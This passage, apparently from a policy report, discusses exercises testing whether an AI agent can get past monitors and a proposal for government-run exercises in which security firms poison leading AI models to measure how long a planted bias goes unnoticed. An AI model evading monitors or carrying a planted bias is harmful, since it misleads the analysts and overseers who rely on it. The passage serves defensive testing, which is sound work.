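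Both exercises tested whether an agent could get past the monitors, but neither left a planted act in place to see how many months it would take someone to notice, which is the number needed for the estimate. No government agency appears to have published such a test. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading AI models. If some of the poisoned models then went to analysts who did not know which models were safe, an agency could measure how long a bias goes unnoticed in its own offices. It would have to use practice assessments, because a planted bias in a real one could mislead the government.
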